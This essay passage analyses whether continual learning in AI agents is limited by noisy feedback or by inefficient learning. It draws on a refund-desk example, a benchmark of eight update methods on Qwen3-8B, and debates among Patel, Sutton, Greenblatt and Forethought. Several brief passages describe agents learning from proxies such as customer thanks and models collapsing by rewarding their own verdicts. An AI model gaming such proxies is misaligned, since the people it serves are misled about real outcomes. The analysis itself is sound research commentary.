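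This evidence is indirect. A fairer test would show people and models the same mistakes with explanations, wait, and then compare how they handled new cases. At the refund desk, a supervisor might explain that refunds go back to the original card because thieves buy goods with stolen cards and ask for the refund to go elsewhere. A good clerk would probably also suspect a customer who wanted to exchange an expensive kettle for gift cards. An AI agent might make the same connection while the explanation was in its context. If the system had saved only the refund rule and not the explanation, the agent would have less reason to question the exchange a month later.

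## Whether weak feedback or inefficient learning is the bottleneck

The owner of the refund desk could pay for better feedback, such as audits and supervisors' corrections, or wait for a model that learns more from the existing feedback. If today's models would learn the job well from better feedback, then weak feedback is the bottleneck. A clerk gets thank-yous, refund records and occasional corrections, and if a better learner could manage with those, the bottleneck is inefficient learning.

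### Patel's argument about data

Patel makes the best-known case that inefficient learning is the bottleneck, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) and in his later essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. The argument has four steps.

1. AI models need far more data than people do to become competent.
2. Evolution, the senses and the size of the brain don't explain the difference.
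3. Most jobs supply little data about any one workplace, and nobody can replay the work to produce more.
4. A model will therefore master such jobs only if it can learn a lot from a little.

For the first step, Patel estimates that a person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, roughly 100,000 to a million times as much. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data.

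Patel's point about later training, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025), matters more for jobs. According to Patel, AI companies hire at least hundreds of experts to write examples and scoring guides for each new skill, and the model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task. A programmer who already knows several languages doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another. Patel adds that spending on this training makes little sense if a human-like learner is close, because it could learn Excel at work. This argument is weaker evidence, since a company may want to sell a model that uses Excel this year whatever it expects to invent next year.

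### How much of the gap survives a fair comparison

One objection is that evolution gave people a head start. Patel replies that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, of which 1% to 2% codes for proteins, while a leading model's weights take up terabytes. He thinks that evolution supplied good settings and goals for learning, but that the genome is too small to store the knowledge itself.

Another objection is that people learn from sight and sound as well as words. Patel puts the total at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. Estimates based on how much data the eyes send to the brain are far higher, at around 15 times the information in a large text collection by age 12. But people who are blind or deaf from birth are just as intelligent as everyone else, so most of this extra data can't be essential.

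Size might also help, since the brain has around 100 trillion connections, compared with Patel's estimate of 5 trillion weights in a leading model, and larger models need less data. Patel tests this with a formula from DeepMind's Chinchilla study,

loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28,

where loss is the error in predicting text, N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer divides computing power optimally between size and data, the size term is 0.28/0.34 ≈ 0.82 times the data term. An infinitely large model would have no size term, so its data term could grow to 1.82 times the old value without raising the loss. That allows D to shrink by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5, which Patel rounds to 10. Size alone therefore can't explain a gap of thousands or more, at least for models that learn as today's do.

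Prior knowledge explains more of the gap than Patel allows. Rachit Dubey and colleagues (2018) disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players couldn't recognise them. People finished the original in less than two minutes but took more than 20 to finish the disguised version. Much of their speed in the original came from already knowing what things like ladders are for. A new driver has the same kind of advantage over a network that starts with random weights.

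Developers have also had little reason to use data sparingly while text was easy to get. Training on the same text four times works almost as well as training on four times as much text. In games, EfficientZero V2 learns to predict what its moves will do and plans with those predictions. Its average score after two hours of play on 26 Atari games was above the human average, though people still did better on 11 of them. Patel points out that the original EfficientZero played dozens of simulated games for each real step. Such systems need less real experience because they do more computation, but they also need a good simulation, which is much harder to build for customers than for Atari.

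In-context learning narrows the gap further. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool correctly after reading its documentation once. This allows a fairer comparison with an educated adult, because both start out knowing a great deal. Patel accepts that models learn efficiently within a session. His later, narrower complaint is that one session can teach a person something lasting but doesn't contain enough data to improve a model's weights by current methods.

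Patel illustrates the difference between context and weights with Llama 3 70B, an older open model. Its temporary memory of the context grows by 320 kilobytes with every token it reads. Its weights amount to only 0.075 bits per training token (70 billion weights of 16 bits each, divided by 15 trillion tokens), about 35 million times less. The detailed memory probably helps the model learn quickly in context, but a million tokens would fill 320 gigabytes, so the model can't keep everything it reads this way.

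The million-to-one comparison is therefore a poor guide to on-the-job learning. The relevant gap is between what a model can learn in its context and what the same model can learn in its weights. Patel suspects that this gap is due more to the training objective than to the network's design, and he thinks self-distillation might transfer a session's lessons to the weights. He imagines that in late 2027 an agent will work with someone for a week, get a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and train on what it learned if the rating is positive. This would greatly improve the learning, but it would still depend on the feedback, because a user who gives a thumbs-up also approves any mistakes from that week that they haven't noticed.

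### Sutton's answer to the shortage of feedback

Richard Sutton, who helped pioneer reinforcement learning, and his former student David Silver also think the bottleneck is in the learner, but they expect no shortage of feedback. VentureBeat's *The era of experience will unleash self-learning AI agents across the web* reports that they believe progress from human data alone is slowing and that agents' own experience will eventually dwarf that data. They think reward should come from what an agent's actions do in the world, rather than from people judging those actions in advance. Any agent that can act in the world and keep learning would then have ample reward to learn from.

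Sutton and Khurram Javed, who co-founded Oak Lab, explain the algorithmic side in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. Their "big world hypothesis" is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation, so the agent must constantly adjust it to the part of the world it is in, however much it trained before release.

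Javed calls the obstacle "absolutely an algorithmic gap". If a developer updates a whole model on one example, the update damages what the model already knew. Cursor avoids this by averaging over many users, but that doesn't suit someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific. Sutton proposes two changes:

- Each weight gets its own learning speed, which the system also learns. Most weights then barely move when a new example arrives.
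- The system keeps adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training uses up the variety that a network starts with.

Javed thinks developers would have to train a new model from scratch with these algorithms, because the model has to learn how to learn during training. The remedy is still a research plan, and Sutton hopes to show in the next couple of years that the algorithms work well together.

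Even if a better way of updating the weights works, a refund desk would still have less usable feedback than Sutton and Silver's argument suggests. The desk produces plenty of measurements, but most are proxies, and better updates wouldn't make them more accurate. The argument fits a walking robot better, because a fall gives immediate and unmistakable feedback.

### Greenblatt's two deficits

Replying to Patel in June 2025, Greenblatt blamed both weak feedback and inefficient learning. He thinks people learn at work mostly by noticing, or hearing from a colleague, that something went well or badly and then changing what they do. He thinks reinforcement learning could work the same way, but that current models are worse than people at robust self-verification, which stays accurate even when training rewards a favorable verdict, and at sample efficiency, which matters most when outside feedback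 is rare.

Self-verification is partly a form of feedback, because it supplies a signal when nobody else does. Shafayat and colleagues' models learned to agree with themselves and collapsed, which supports Greenblatt's emphasis on robustness. He regards both deficits as differences of degree and says that AI is improving at both. But when a reader asked for evidence that reinforcement learning was becoming more sample-efficient, he conceded that little was public and relied largely on the companies' strong incentive to improve it.

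Models might also make poor use of good feedback because their earlier training included few examples of people learning from it. The long texts they learn from are mostly books and documents, which seldom show someone failing, getting a correction and doing better. Steven Byrnes argues in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* that more examples wouldn't be enough, because a model can't acquire real continual learning by imitation. Reinforcement learning can at least teach a model to use feedback within a session, as Gehring and colleagues showed using test results as the feedback. Developers could extend this by rewarding a model when its notes help a later copy of it with a similar task.

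### Whether notes could make both problems smaller

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the current path of AI progress. He calls it an "algorithmic nerd snipe", a puzzle that researchers find too tempting to leave alone. Transformer quotes his prediction that larger and better systems will end up with something indistinguishable from human learning anyway. It also quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thinks models would transform society even if they never learned continually.

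The arithmetic supports Lambert's view for jobs that mainly require facts. If the refund agent handles 300 cases a day and writes a 20-token note after every tenth one, it adds 600 tokens of notes a day. If half of a million-token context were free for notes, filling it would take more than two years, and by then a newer model could condense them.

Skills are harder to learn from notes. In Tablan and colleagues' work, notes helped an agent repeat tasks but not handle new ones, and Patel doubts that notes can teach anyone to play the saxophone. He also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a model may do worse when its context is longer than those it trained on. Even a model that handles long contexts well still needs a source of correct lessons.

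The computer scientist Bing Liu told Transformer that human-level learning would require an AI system to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it was trying to solve, and absorb new information without overwriting the old. The first two requirements concern finding a signal, and the third concerns learning from it. Lambert's approach might avoid the overwriting, but an agent that keeps notes still has to find the right lessons.

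### How errors raise the number of cases needed

The two limits partly trade off, because an efficient learner can put up with more noise. Suppose the shop compares two ways of handling refunds. After each case it gets a verdict of success or failure, but chance flips the verdict with probability e. If one way truly succeeds with probability p, the share of its cases with a verdict of success is

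p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p.

The first part, e, is the same for both ways of working. A true difference of 5 percentage points between them therefore shrinks to 5 × (1 − 2e) points. The random variation in each verdict stays about the same when success rates are near 50%. As in the repeat-purchase calculation, the number of cases needed rises with the square of the shrinkage, so errors multiply it by

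1/(1 − 2e)².

The table applies this to a choice between two methods that succeed 50% and 55% of the time, using the same comparison error rates as before.

| Verdicts flipped | Cases needed for each way | Compared with perfect feedback | Time at 300 cases a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,560 | 1 time | 10 days |
| 10% | 2,440 | 1.6 times | 16 days |
| 30% | 9,800 | 6 times | 65 days |
| 45% | 157,000 | 100 times | almost 3 years |

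A learner that needed only a sixth as many cases could learn as well from feedback with 30% errors as today's learner does from error-free feedback. The shop could get the same benefit by removing the errors. Errors do even more harm when successes are rare. At a success rate of about 1%, flipping 10% of the verdicts multiplies the number of cases needed by about 15, because false successes greatly outnumber real ones.

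The calculation assumes that customers' errors are random, but they often follow a pattern. Suppose an agent that refunds at once is right in 70% of cases and gets thanks in 90%. An agent that checks the card first is right in 80%, but customers dislike waiting and thank it in only 85%. If the shop tries each agent on ten cases and keeps the one with more thanks, it will choose the worse agent somewhat more than half the time. With 100 cases each, it will do so about 86% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost certainly will.

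More data only makes the shop more confident in the wrong answer, and a more efficient learner would reach the same mistake sooner. Correcting it requires a signal with different errors, such as a check of the payment record.

### Changing the feedback and keeping the learner

Kongsilp's 127 simulations come close to testing feedback directly, because each comparison kept the same base model and changed the judge. The shopping models trained on the true outcome did far better than those that judged themselves, so better feedback was enough to improve this learner's performance on this simple task.

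The amount of feedback mattered as well as its accuracy. Models that learned from the user's stated verdict got at most seven lessons in two weeks, none of them a failure. Three of the five still reached 54 to 61 points, but the other two stayed between 14 and 19. In a later experiment, models got about 250 to 270 lessons from the true outcome, and all five ended close to 62 points. With seven lessons or fewer, success seems to have depended on luck. A more efficient learner might have succeeded every time.

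### Changing the learner and keeping the tasks

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* ran the opposite test in July 2026, comparing eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small model, on tasks that arrived in stages. After each stage, the researchers tested the model on that stage and the others, to see what it had kept and whether it was better prepared for what came next.

Two methods did not change the model's weights. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, and ACE maintains a playbook of notes. Four methods changed all the weights. Supervised fine-tuning imitates correct answers, and SDFT also pushes the model's predictions towards those of its previous version. GRPO is reinforcement learning from several attempts at each task, and SDPO trains on pairs of better and worse attempts. The last two methods compress information. Cartridges attaches a small trained memory to a frozen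 model, and In-place TTT adjusts some weights for each input, then resets them.

All eight methods went through three series of tasks:

- **New subjects.** The model trained on 500 examples each of using tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions, in that order.
- **Changed facts.** The researchers compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from November 2025 to February 2026. The model had to learn 500 changed facts at each stage without losing facts that had stayed the same.
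- **Share prices.** The model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether each share would rise or fall over the next 30 days. It trained on about 500 reports a year, from 2015 to 2020.

| Method | New subjects | Changed facts | Share prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it | Learned the most, but lost some unchanged facts | Did worse on later years |
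| ACE | Gained, then fell back at the same point | Same pattern as GEPA, but weaker | Did better on past years, failed on later ones |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Ended below its starting level on at least one subject | No effect in a cleaned-up test | Stayed near chance |
| SDFT | Ended at or above its starting level on all three | Lost about half its score on unchanged facts | About 50% on past years, up to 62% on later ones |
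| SDPO | Ended above its starting level on finance and biology | Struggled to learn, and lost some unchanged facts | Held up on later years |
| GRPO | Ended below its starting level on at least one subject | Best of the methods that change all the weights | Fell on past and later years |
| Cartridges | Flat or falling | Slightly below its starting level | Steady at 55% to 58% |
| In-place TTT | Flat or falling | Little change | Between 34.5% and 51.5% |

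No method did well throughout. Of the methods that change the model's weights, online reinforcement learning (GRPO) was the best at replacing old facts without losing others. It gained 6.2 points at the second stage but only 1.6 on average, which is less than one question on a 50-question test. GEPA learned more of the new facts because it could write them directly into the prompt, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

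Some of these trade-offs came from the test. Many Wikipedia edits only change formatting, so the researchers removed those. They also gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. In this cleaner version, SDFT no longer damaged unchanged facts, but it didn't learn the new ones. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changes, with SDPO up from 0.17.

The share-price task shows how noise affects reinforcement learning. Suppose even an ideal reader could predict the direction correctly only 55% of the time. Each result then resembles a correct verdict with a 45% chance of being flipped, and by the formula above, 500 reports are worth about five clean examples. The errors probably weren't independent, because most shares fall together when the market falls. GRPO compares attempts by their reward, so an unlucky result makes it reinforce the wrong answer.

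GRPO can learn despite noise, however, as Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues' forecaster showed. That model stated probabilities, whereas the model here had to answer "up" or "down" and was updated only about 16 times for each year of reports. SDFT's 62% is also weaker evidence than it looks. If it refers to 2020 alone, it means 31 correct answers out of 50, and coin tosses would do at least that well about 6% of the time.

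A fourth series of tasks, set in a copy of Gmail, had steps that each depended on the one before, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. ACE's playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success rate on three-step tasks from 32.4% to 46.5%. Before training, Qwen3-8B never completed more than one step. After learning to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, it completed 40.0% of three-step tasks and 6.7% of ten-step ones. These results can't show which method is better, because the two models differed and got different help. Some of the playbook's gain may also come from remembering particular tasks, since the researchers didn't set any aside for testing.

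The comparison is a weaker test of self-distillation than the methods' names suggest. In Shenfeld and colleagues' original SDFT, the teacher sees an expert's example. Here the teacher was the model from the previous stage, which would naturally preserve what it had already learned. Hübotter and colleagues' self-distillation method, SDPO, can learn from error messages, but the version tested here didn't. The researchers used one small model without extended reasoning and warn against reading the results as a ranking. The results do show that, with the same tasks, the choice of method can decide whether a model improves or gets worse.

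### Which limit applies to which work

Taken together, the evidence doesn't support one bottleneck for every kind of work. The following is a reasonable guess for current models.

| Work | Main limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Programming with good tests | Feedback on what the tests miss | Unlimited practice makes up for inefficient learning |
| Suggestions to millions of users | Systematic errors in feedback | Large numbers cancel random noise, but not users' shared mistakes |
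| One company's facts and rules | Often neither | Notes can hold them if staff supply them correctly |
| Skilled work under a supervisor | Learning | Corrections are informative but rare |
| Service that customers can't check | Feedback | Customers approve failures they can't see |
| Lawsuits, elections and new businesses | Both | Results are few and late, and people learn slowly from them too |

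Patel's argument is strongest for skilled work under a supervisor, such as his video editors do. The refund desk fits several rows of the table. Its agent could read the returns policy from notes, but the shop should deal with misleading thanks from customers before paying for an agent that learns better.

### An experiment that could decide

An experiment would have to change both the feedback and the learning method to show how the two interact. It could use the same refund cases to compare saved notes, reinforcement learning and self-distillation, each with four kinds of feedback: the true outcome of every case, the same outcomes with 30% flipped at random, the true outcome of only one case in 20, and customers' thanks. It would measure how many cases a model needed before it could handle new kinds of refund a month later.

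New clerks could work through the same cases as the models, with the same four kinds of feedback. If both clerks and models improved when they saw true outcomes, and neither improved when they received only thanks, feedback would be the main limit. If clerks also improved when they saw only one outcome in 20, and the models didn't, inefficient learning would be the main limit. If one of the models' learning methods worked as well as the clerks' learning, the bottleneck would be the choice of method, which a shop could fix without waiting for a new kind of AI.

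Each of the twelve combinations would need several runs, because Kongsilp's results varied widely even between models with the same judge. Ten runs of each would make 120, slightly fewer than he carried out. Paying the clerks would probably cost more than the computing.

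## How feedback supply affects whether gains come suddenly or gradually

Once AI models can learn on the job, they might become far more useful within a year or two, or they might improve over a decade or more as one occupation after another starts to supply good feedback. Patel argued in his June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast that the change would be sudden. A person can learn only one or two jobs at a time, but copies of a model could work as bookkeepers, travel agents and refund clerks on the same day, and its developer could combine what they all learn. Patel expected "a huge discontinuity in the value of the models" once this works. He thought such a model might soon become a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, even if nobody improved its algorithms further.

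In December 2025 Patel passed on a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge about how the pooling could work. Specialised agents would do jobs and send what they learn to a central model, which would train on it in batches. Cursor's five-hour updates are a simple version, with one shared model and one kind of work. Patel conceded in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) that merging many separately updated versions of a model may be harder than updating one user's version, but he expects developers to manage it.

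The argument for a jump has four premises.

1. Most jobs supply feedback that shows which actions worked.
2. Lessons from one customer help with other customers.
3. Customers let the developer train on their data.
4. Learning from the work costs less than the improvement is worth.

The premise about feedback is the most doubtful. It holds for much of programming, but in the simulated airline, customers approved of failures more often than successes. Pooling feedback cancels random errors but not the ones that customers everywhere make. It can also spread the damage, because a bad habit learned from customers' mistaken thanks would affect all 5,000 of the provider's shops instead of just one.

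### Lessons for one firm and lessons for everyone

Shared updates already work where large numbers of people supply the same kind of feedback, as with Cursor Tab. GitHub trained its Copilot models on Microsoft employees' sessions and saw higher acceptance rates in several languages, though it gave no figures. Tencent trained a code model on its own programmers' edits, and the model also did better with users outside the company.

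Other lessons apply to only one workplace. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said a model could easily learn this. Patel answers that it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a training process for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task. Pooling wouldn't help much either, because other labs prepare their slides differently.

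A refund agent would learn both kinds of lesson. Learning to check the payment record before naming the card would help in every shop. Learning to believe customers who report cracks, because a new courier drops things, would help the shop that uses that courier but cost the others money. That shop might also see only a few cracked kettles a month to learn from.

Even general lessons have diminishing returns. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal from their work and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts that the millionth would often see something important that the other 999,999 had missed. Suppose that every tenfold increase in copies halved the agent's error rate. Going from 1,000 copies to a million would then cut errors from 8% to 1%, but more than half of that improvement would come by the time there were 10,000 copies. Pooling should be most valuable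 for rare problems. A shop with 300 cases a day would see a one-in-a-million problem about once every nine years, while the provider would see it more than once a day.

### Who may train on business data

The main providers don't train on business customers' data unless the customer agrees. The table summarises the rules in OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*.

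| Provider | Default for business customers | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No training | The customer opts in |
| Anthropic | No training | The customer opts in, or someone sends feedback or a bug report |
| Google Cloud | No training | The customer gives permission or an instruction |

Anthropic's exception for feedback covers the whole conversation, not only the rating. When an employee clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Employers on its team and enterprise plans can switch the buttons off. Business customers can also volunteer their sessions through Anthropic's Development Partner Program. OpenAI offers custom models but reserves each one for the customer who ordered it, so other customers don't benefit from what it learns.

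Individual users, many of them programmers, supply much more feedback from real work than companies do. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) lets the company train on the chats and coding sessions of individual subscribers who allow it. GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) went further in April 2026 by including data from individual Copilot users unless they opt out, but it excludes GitHub's business plans.

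Companies have a commercial reason to refuse. Forlini (2026) reports in *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* that some executives fear their methods will leak to competitors through the model. When Anthropic began keeping chats with its strongest models for 30 days, an adviser to business customers described an "almost allergic reaction". Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned that companies not only pay for AI but also give up knowledge to make it useful, though he has a commercial interest in the issue because Microsoft sells AI services itself.

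Removing names from the data doesn't resolve this fear. Brown (2026), in *Customer data for AI use*, gives the example of a manufacturer that shares twenty years of equipment-failure records with an AI company. Even if the records contain no names or serial numbers, a model could still learn from them which early signs of trouble the manufacturer has discovered and which repairs work. On-the-job learning is supposed to capture these same lessons.

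Permission to train on customers' work may become easier to get. Patel predicts that AI companies will subsidise customers who let models train on their sessions, and may withhold their best models from those who don't. Some vendors may already have it. According to PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* (2026), standard software contracts let AI vendors train on customers' source code, financial records and legal documents.

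Business data also has a market price. Bomey (2026), in *Google pays $10M for Spirit Airlines emails, chats, documents*, describes a bankruptcy auction in which Google bid for about 100 million emails and 500 million chats from an airline that had shut down, to improve its products and AI models. Broderick (2026), in *Google gets approval to buy Spirit Airlines data for AI training*, reported in November that the purchase could go ahead. The price is less than two cents a message, even before counting the spreadsheets and other documents. But it is weak evidence of what a healthy airline would charge, because a defunct one has no business left to protect.

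Some developers are planning for little pooling. In a newsletter, Clark describes Noeri, a start-up that has raised $110 million to build many small models, each of which keeps learning from one organisation's own data. This approach avoids most of the permission problem, but it gives up the pooled learning that Patel's jump depends on.

### What efficient learning might cost

In a reply to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, Greenblatt wrote that the jump might not be so rapid if learning a lot from each example takes a great deal of computing. He estimated that a human brain does about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and that AI developers would soon use 10²⁷ to train one model, over 3,000 times as much. If a model could match the best human learners while using no more computing than a brain, developers could make vastly superhuman AI almost at once. He concluded that models will either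 stay less efficient than people at learning from examples or need more computing for each example.

A high cost would matter less for general lessons than for local ones, because many shops could share it. If an efficient method used $300 of computing per refund case, a shop that wanted to learn from all 300 of its daily cases would pay $90,000 a day. A provider that studied one instructive case and shared the lesson with 5,000 shops would spend six cents per shop. A local lesson, like the one about the courier, would still cost the full $300 because only one shop could use it.

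Running a separate version of the model for each customer can also be expensive. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3, a large open model, uses its chips fully only when writing more than 2,400 texts at once with the same weights. A person using their own version alone might need over 100 times as much computing for the same output. A big company could use the chips fully, but a shop with 300 cases a day couldn't. Adapters would avoid most of this cost because many customers can share the main model, so Patel's estimate applies only if a firm's lessons require changing all the weights.

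### A broken early version first

Patel expects some warning before the jump. In the essay that predicted it, he argued that AI companies release new methods quickly, so the public will see a broken early version of on-the-job learning before one that works as well as a person's. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI could learn any office job as easily as a human does. In December 2025 he compared the likely path to that of in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers have been improving ever since.

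The two predictions can both be true only if the early versions are worth little. If a half-working version already provides a third of the value, less remains to be gained in a jump. Zvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, adds that people would find many other ways to get more out of existing models, which would also raise the starting point for any jump.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, answered Patel with a more detailed gradual path. In the scenario, developers add another round of training every week, and later every day, with a growing share of data from real jobs. Their method is clumsy in early 2027, but better ones replace it by the middle of that year. Kokotajlo gave even odds of flexible on-the-job learning by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, because he expects AI to speed up the research. The gains on this path are gradual but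 take only months, so a company that reviews its software once a year might still see a sudden jump.

Patel has become less sure that progress will stay evenly spread among AI companies. In December 2025 he expected rivals to copy the first company's method quickly, as they had copied earlier advances. By August 2026 he was predicting that a lead would grow, because the best model attracts the most useful work and so learns the most. Both predictions could be true, because a rival can copy a training method without getting the feedback from another company's customers.

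### The order in which jobs would change

If feedback determines how fast AI systems improve, gains should come first where it is accurate, quick and plentiful. They have already started in programming. High-volume work that a program can check against records, such as matching invoices or processing simple insurance claims, would probably come next. Video editing and routine contracts should take longer, because a supervisor's corrections are few and often reflect one firm's taste. Therapy and financial advice would come later still, since clients may not know even after a year whether the help was good. Work on lawsuits and new businesses would come last.

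The same order applies within a job. The refund agent could learn to choose the right card long before it learned to tell honest complaints about cracked kettles from false ones. Data permissions could change this order, for instance if hospitals or banks refused to share records that contain good feedback. So could training before release, which might make a model competent at legal work before it has learned anything from a client.

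The same gains can look sudden within an occupation and gradual across the economy. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that there are ten occupations of equal size and AI can do 40% of the work in each. On-the-job learning raises that share to 90% within a year of an occupation getting good enough feedback, and one occupation gets there each year. The share jumps by 50 points in each occupation, but across all ten it rises by only five points a year for a decade.

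Now suppose that six of the ten occupations already have adequate feedback and lack only a better learning algorithm. When that algorithm arrives, the overall share rises by 30 points in one year. The other four still need better feedback.

### Inventing the efficient learner first

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that such an algorithm is likely to arrive, and that a shortage of data won't stop it. The essay describes three phases. In the first, developers keep scaling up models until AI matches people at AI research. AI then improves its own software faster and faster inside data centres, which the essay calls a software intelligence explosion. It learns most other jobs only after that, using a much more efficient learning method that it has invented by then.

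Forethought accepts that data shortages could seriously delay the first phase and slow the second. Current models learned today's research methods from millions of human-written articles and programs, and no such library would exist for methods that AI had just invented. Data of higher quality than people can produce would also be harder to make. But these problems would slow every stage. If three rounds of progress would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each took 50% longer, they would take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and progress would still accelerate. Forethought would be surprised if the delays more than doubled the length of the explosion.

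Forethought argues that a learning method invented in a data centre could also work in an office, because learning algorithms transfer well to new tasks even though trained models transfer poorly. For example, the algorithm behind AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned both chess and Go, but a network trained on chess can't play Go.

Patel objects to an earlier step. He finds it implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover what human researchers have sought for decades. Epoch AI's recent test gives his view some support, since both models fell far short of a training method that people had already invented. Greenblatt agrees with Forethought about the order of events. He expects AI to automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, by using huge amounts of computing and practice to make up for inefficient learning.

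Forethought thinks that collecting the remaining data would be quick if AI learned efficiently. If 1,000 people in an occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to study. Companies reluctant to share their data could sell it at a high price, or let AI train on it under a contract that reserves the resulting model for their own use. Forethought admits that distrust, employees' resistance or legal barriers could block such deals, and that learning would be slower without pooled data. It still guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion, because once one firm had adopted AI, its rivals would soon have to adopt it too.

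Efficient learning helps more with a shortage of examples than with a shortage of reliable results. Recordings of 1,000 refund clerks would show what the clerks did, but not which of the customers they refused had been telling the truth. An efficient learner could still become as good as a capable clerk, because clerks learned the job from feedback that was no better. Weak feedback therefore doesn't rule out a sudden rise to roughly human level, which would be enough to automate a great deal of work.

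If the limit is feedback rather than the algorithm, the assumption that most jobs supply usable feedback is wrong. Pooling, permission and cheap updates can't make up for the missing feedback, because they only spread what the agents have learned, whether right or wrong. AI might then become far better than people at programming while staying close to the level of competent staff at judging refund claims.

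Cheap AI labour could improve the feedback too. Agents could phone every customer a week after a refund, or investigate a random sample of claims more thoroughly than a shop can afford today. But they couldn't make customers come back sooner, so even a perfect learner that relied on whether customers bought again within three months would get only about four full rounds of results a year. A provider with 5,000 shops could still test many versions of the agent in each round.
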